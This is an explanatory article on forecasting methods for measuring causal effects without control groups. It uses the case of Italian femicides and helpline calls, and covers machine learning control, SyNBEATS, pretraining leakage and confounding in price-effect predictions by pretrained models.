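
The table shows the estimated effects over six months as percentages of the forecast totals. It also shows estimates from Causal-ARIMA, an older kind of time-series model that Menchetti and colleagues adapted for measuring effects.

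| Outcome | Tramontano, TabPFN | Tramontano, Causal-ARIMA | Cecchettin, TabPFN | Cecchettin, Causal-ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline calls | +29% | +18% | +48% | +63% |
| Reports of abuse | −1% | +1% | +23% | +12% |
| Reports of stalking | +3% | +1% | +13% | +8% |
| Reports of sexual violence | +3% | +1% | +8% | +4% |
| All femicides | +4% | −9% | −27% | −22% |
| Killings from jealousy or possessiveness | −2% | +20% | −34% | −7% |

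The rise in calls after Cecchettin's death is the clearest result. TabPFN forecast a total of about 34,700 calls over six months, and the helpline received about 16,500 more than that. In December there were 6,659 extra calls (95% interval 3,985 to 7,969). By April the estimate had fallen to 264, with an interval that included zero.

The evidence for Tramontano is weaker. TabPFN's intervals exclude zero in five of the six months, but every monthly Causal-ARIMA interval includes it. TabPFN's intervals are probably too narrow, because the program treats each month's forecast as certain when forecasting the next. For these calls, the interval narrows from about 1,150 calls wide in the first month to 870 in the sixth, although forecasts normally become less certain further ahead. Cerqua and colleagues warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals for the effect.

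They also compared the methods' errors in the six months before each killing. Across the six outcomes and three main cases, TabPFN had the smallest error in nine comparisons, Causal-ARIMA in eight and another pretrained model, TabICLv2, in one. Each forecast looked only one month ahead, so these results are weak evidence of which method is best over six months.

The estimate for femicides after Cecchettin's death is about 14 fewer than the 51 expected. If such deaths occur independently, a total of 51 would typically vary by about 7 through chance alone, and the forecast adds further uncertainty. Cerqua and colleagues are therefore right not to claim that publicity prevented killings. The data can't exclude a modest copycat effect either, because chance variation alone could have hidden a rise of about 30% after Tramontano's death.

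Calls also seemed to rise by 27% after Abbas's death, but the estimate changed to −2% when the researchers replaced unusual pandemic months in 2020 with averages from earlier years.

### An overlapping law and earlier killings

A new law strengthening protection against domestic violence took effect on 9 December 2023, soon after Cecchettin's death. A forecast made from data up to October can't account for the law's effects. Garriga, Sanz and colleagues (2026), in *CEPAE*, illustrate the same weakness with a forecast that misses a later drop unrelated to the event.

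Cerqua and colleagues argue that the law can't explain a response that began before it took effect. This is persuasive for helpline calls, which clearly exceeded the Causal-ARIMA forecast in November, but less so for police reports, since abuse reports clearly exceeded the forecast only from December and stalking reports only from January. Cecchettin's death reportedly sped up the final vote on the law, so some of the law's effect may be part of the killing's total effect, though it would still differ from the effect of news coverage.

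Earlier killings also affect the forecasts. Another woman's killing became major news at the end of August 2024, and over the following months the outcomes fell below the forecasts. The forecasts were probably too high because they started from levels that the Cecchettin case had raised and that were already returning to normal. Similarly, if the response to Tramontano's death would soon have faded, the forecasts for the Cecchettin case could be too high, which would make its estimated effects too small.

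### The machine learning control method

When an event affects many places or people, an analyst can forecast each one separately and average the results. Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti (2022), in *Causal inference and policy evaluation without a control group*, call their version the machine learning control method. It uses panel data, which follow the same units over several periods:

1. Collect the outcome and other characteristics of each unit, such as a town's exam results and unemployment.
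2. Train several machine-learning algorithms on the periods before the event, and tune their settings by testing their forecasts within those periods.
3. Keep the algorithm with the most accurate forecasts.
4. Forecast each unit's outcome after the event.
5. Subtract the forecast from the observed outcome.
6. Average the differences over all units, or over groups of interest.

With exam results for 2013 to 2019, for example, an analyst could train each algorithm on data up to 2017 and test it on 2018, then train it on data up to 2018 and test it on 2019. The analyst would then use the algorithm that did best in these tests to forecast 2020.

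Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti used the method to estimate the pandemic's effect on pupils in Italian local labour markets. Results generally fell, most of all in areas that already had higher unemployment and inequality and lower educational attainment. The method can find such differences because it estimates a separate effect for each area. It also allows the event in one area to affect another, in which case each estimate includes both the direct effect and the spillovers.

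### Why an average needs unbiased forecasts

Botosaru and colleagues care more about forecasts being right on average than about choosing the most accurate algorithm. Accuracy often comes from accepting some bias in return for less random error, but averaging over many units removes only the random error.

They recommend fitting a simple function of time to each unit's own past, such as a flat average, a straight line or a parabola. Fitting a straight line to five years of data and extending it one year ahead gives the same forecast as a weighted sum of the five values, with weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from oldest to newest.

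The weights add up to 1. If a series fluctuates around a fixed mean, each past value has the same expected value as the future one, so the weighted sum is right on average. The same is true of a random walk with no drift, so the analyst doesn't need to know which of the two processes produced the data. If there is also a fixed trend, the function must be able to follow it, so a flat average doesn't work for a series that grows steadily.

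The approach can work with very short histories. A flat average needs at least one earlier observation, a straight line two and a parabola three. More complicated curves give noisier forecasts, and Botosaru and colleagues suggest reporting results for several curves. A shared, temporary rise just before the event would still bias a fitted line's forecast, as it did with Oregon's lottery winners.

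Suppose each unit's outcome grows by 1 a year, with independent yearly scatter that has a standard deviation of 10. Forecasting with the average of the last five years gives a value that is 3 too low on average, because those years are centred three years before the forecast date. Extending a straight line fitted to the same five years gives a forecast that is right on average but noisier. The variance of one unit's forecast error, including the scatter in the outcome itself, is 120 for the average and 210 for the line.

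If the errors are independent, averaging over N units divides this variance by N. A shock that hits every unit equally after the event stays at full size. If the shock has variance c², then

mean squared error of the average = bias² + variance/N + c²

The table shows the square root of this total, with no common shock and with one whose standard deviation is 3.

| Number of units | Flat average | Straight line | Flat average, common shock | Straight line, common shock |
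|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The biased forecast is better for one unit, but for 10,000 units without a common shock, its error is about twenty times as large as the line's. With a common shock, even the unbiased forecast has an error of at least 3, however many units there are. Resampling the units won't reveal this error, because every resample contains the same shock.

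Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti see the two approaches as complementary. Simple trends need only the outcome's history, while machine learning can use many other characteristics and show whose outcomes changed most.

### Why a single series needs accuracy

Italy has only one national series of helpline calls, so its forecast error can't be averaged out across units. If the aim is a small squared error, bias and random error matter equally, and a slightly biased forecast can be the better choice if it reduces random error enough. The analyst should still measure the bias with placebo dates, because bias would shift the interval away from the true effect.

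In *Forecasting Algorithms for Causal Inference with Panel Data*, Goldin, Nyarko and Young (2022) aimed for accuracy with SyNBEATS, a neural network for cases with one affected unit and several controls. To forecast California's cigarette sales, it uses California's sales from the previous year and the other states' sales from the current year. The network is a chain of blocks, each of which produces part of the forecast and an estimate of its own input. The next block receives the part of the input that this estimate leaves unexplained, and the final forecast is the sum of all the partial forecasts.

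Goldin and colleagues tested it with placebo runs on the 38 other states and with earlier placebo dates for California. The table gives the typical error in packs per person a year.

| Method | Other states, one year | Other states, five years | California, one year | California, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 14.4 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| Matrix completion | 7.2 | 13.4 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
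| Synthetic control | 7.7 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | 3.7 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| SyNBEATS | 3.6 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| SyNBEATS without other states | 5.3 | 12.8 | 3.1 | 9.6 |

Two-way fixed effects gives each state a constant level and each year a change common to all states. Matrix completion fills in the missing outcomes from patterns shared across states and years. Synthetic difference-in-differences weights the states and the earlier years before comparing changes.

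SyNBEATS is clearly more accurate than synthetic control one year ahead, but its advantage for California almost disappears over five years. Overall, it is only slightly more accurate than synthetic difference-in-differences. Removing the other states, which serve as controls, more than doubles its five-year error for California. This fits the earlier evidence that controls help most over long horizons. In simulations, SyNBEATS lost its advantage with few controls or a short history.

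Machine learning was not better in general. In the one-year test on other states, the error was 8.3 packs for a random forest and 31.0 for a standard neural network, but 5.5 for ordinary linear regression. All the methods performed about equally well on share prices, which are hard to predict from their past values. The greater accuracy of SyNBEATS also made little difference to the conclusion about California. It estimates that the tax cut sales by 192 packs per person over ten years, while synthetic control estimates 207.

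Goldin and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training the network on the first half of the years before the tax, measuring its average error in the second half and subtracting that error from the estimated effect. For California, this reduced the bias but made the estimates much more variable. For West Germany's output before reunification, both bias and variability fell slightly.

Deb, Dwivedi and Basu (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Forecasting for Panel Data* that SyNBEATS has no theoretical guarantees and needs complete data from before the event. Their own method forecast more accurately than SyNBEATS in several simulations. The units in these simulations shared hidden influences that carried over from one period to the next, as their method assumes, so it had an advantage.

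### When the pretraining data include the event

The analyst trains SyNBEATS from scratch and so knows exactly which data it has used, which is harder to know for a pretrained model. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT, three models pretrained on huge collections of time series. Without being fitted to New Zealand's data, the models forecast the country's economic growth at least as well as standard methods. Sudden shocks still made them less accurate, but they recovered faster.

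Pretraining on real series risks leakage, in which information from after the forecast origin gets into the forecast. Suppose an analyst uses data up to 2019 to forecast 2020 without the pandemic. If the model's developers collected its pretraining data in 2023, those data may include the same series in 2020, or similar series from other countries. The model's weights may then reflect what happened in 2020, even though the analyst gave it only pre-event data.

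Leakage usually makes an effect look smaller. Suppose a series would have stayed at 100 but an event lowered it to 80. If leakage moves the forecast 30% of the way towards the observed value, the forecast is 94 and the estimated effect is −14 instead of −20.

Placebo tests may not reveal the problem. If the pretraining data also include the placebo period, the forecasts for that period will look unusually accurate. The analyst could then conclude that the model forecasts well and report too narrow an interval around an effect estimate that is already too small.

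One safeguard is to use a model whose pretraining data end before the event. Another is to use a model pretrained only on artificial data, like the version of TabPFN in the femicide study. Artificial series can't contain Italian helpline calls from December 2023. They may not resemble real calls, but placebo forecasts can measure the resulting forecast error. The analyst must still keep later outcomes out of the table given to the model.

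### Accurate forecasts of sales, wrong effects of prices

In *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) tested whether pretrained models that forecast shop sales well can also predict the effect of changing a price. They used simulated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, for which they could calculate the true effect of any price change.

In one version of the data, shops offered deeper discounts when demand was already high for reasons the data did not record. Low prices therefore coincided with high sales partly because of demand. A model that uses this pattern forecasts well but overestimates the effect of price, a problem economists call confounding.

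In a simple version, suppose demand varies by ξ and shops lower the logarithm of the price by δ·ξ. If the true slope of log sales against log price is β, a model fitted to past sales will find

β − δ·variance(ξ)/variance(log price)

With β = −2, δ = 0.5 and equal variances, the fitted slope is −2.5. A 10% price rise would cut sales by about 17%, but the model predicts 21%. More data from the same shops would reduce the uncertainty around the fitted slope without correcting it.

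With confounding in the data, TabPFN forecast sales slightly better but predicted the effects of price much worse. Its forecast error was 35% of total sales with confounding and 37% without it, while its error in predicting sales after a 10% price change was 9.4% with confounding and 5.2% without. Three other pretrained models, including Chronos-2, made no better price predictions without confounding, so confounding did not explain every failure.

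Hong and colleagues then gave the models data on costs that affected prices but were unrelated to demand. Economists use such variables, called instruments, to isolate the effect of price. When these costs were added as ordinary columns, TabPFN's sales forecasts improved, but its error in predicting the effect of price changes doubled to 19.3%. Predicting no effect would have given an error of 14.4%. Double machine learning, an econometric method designed to use instruments, had an error of 4.6%, although its sales forecasts were slightly worse than TabPFN's original ones.

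With real supermarket data, Hong and colleagues could check only whether the models predicted lower sales after a price rise. Of the four pretrained models, TabPFN forecast breakfast cereal sales most accurately but predicted a fall in only 79% of cases, while Chronos-2 was the least accurate and predicted a fall in 94%.

TabPFN's forecasts in the femicide study could still be accurate despite these results, which come from a different task. Hong and colleagues asked the models to predict sales at a price the shop had not chosen, whereas Cerqua and colleagues asked for the continuation of a series under its usual conditions. That is an ordinary forecasting task, and accurate forecasts of earlier months are relevant evidence that a model can do it.

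The timing of the event can still confound the estimate. If a shop cuts prices because it expects a busy week, sales would have exceeded an ordinary forecast even without the cut, and the estimated effect is too large. The date of a killing is unlikely to depend on recent trends in helpline calls, but whether the killing becomes national news may depend on how much attention the public is already paying to violence against women. Cerqua and colleagues chose their main cases by how much coverage they received. If public attention was already growing in autumn 2023, some of the extra calls might have come even without Cecchettin's death.
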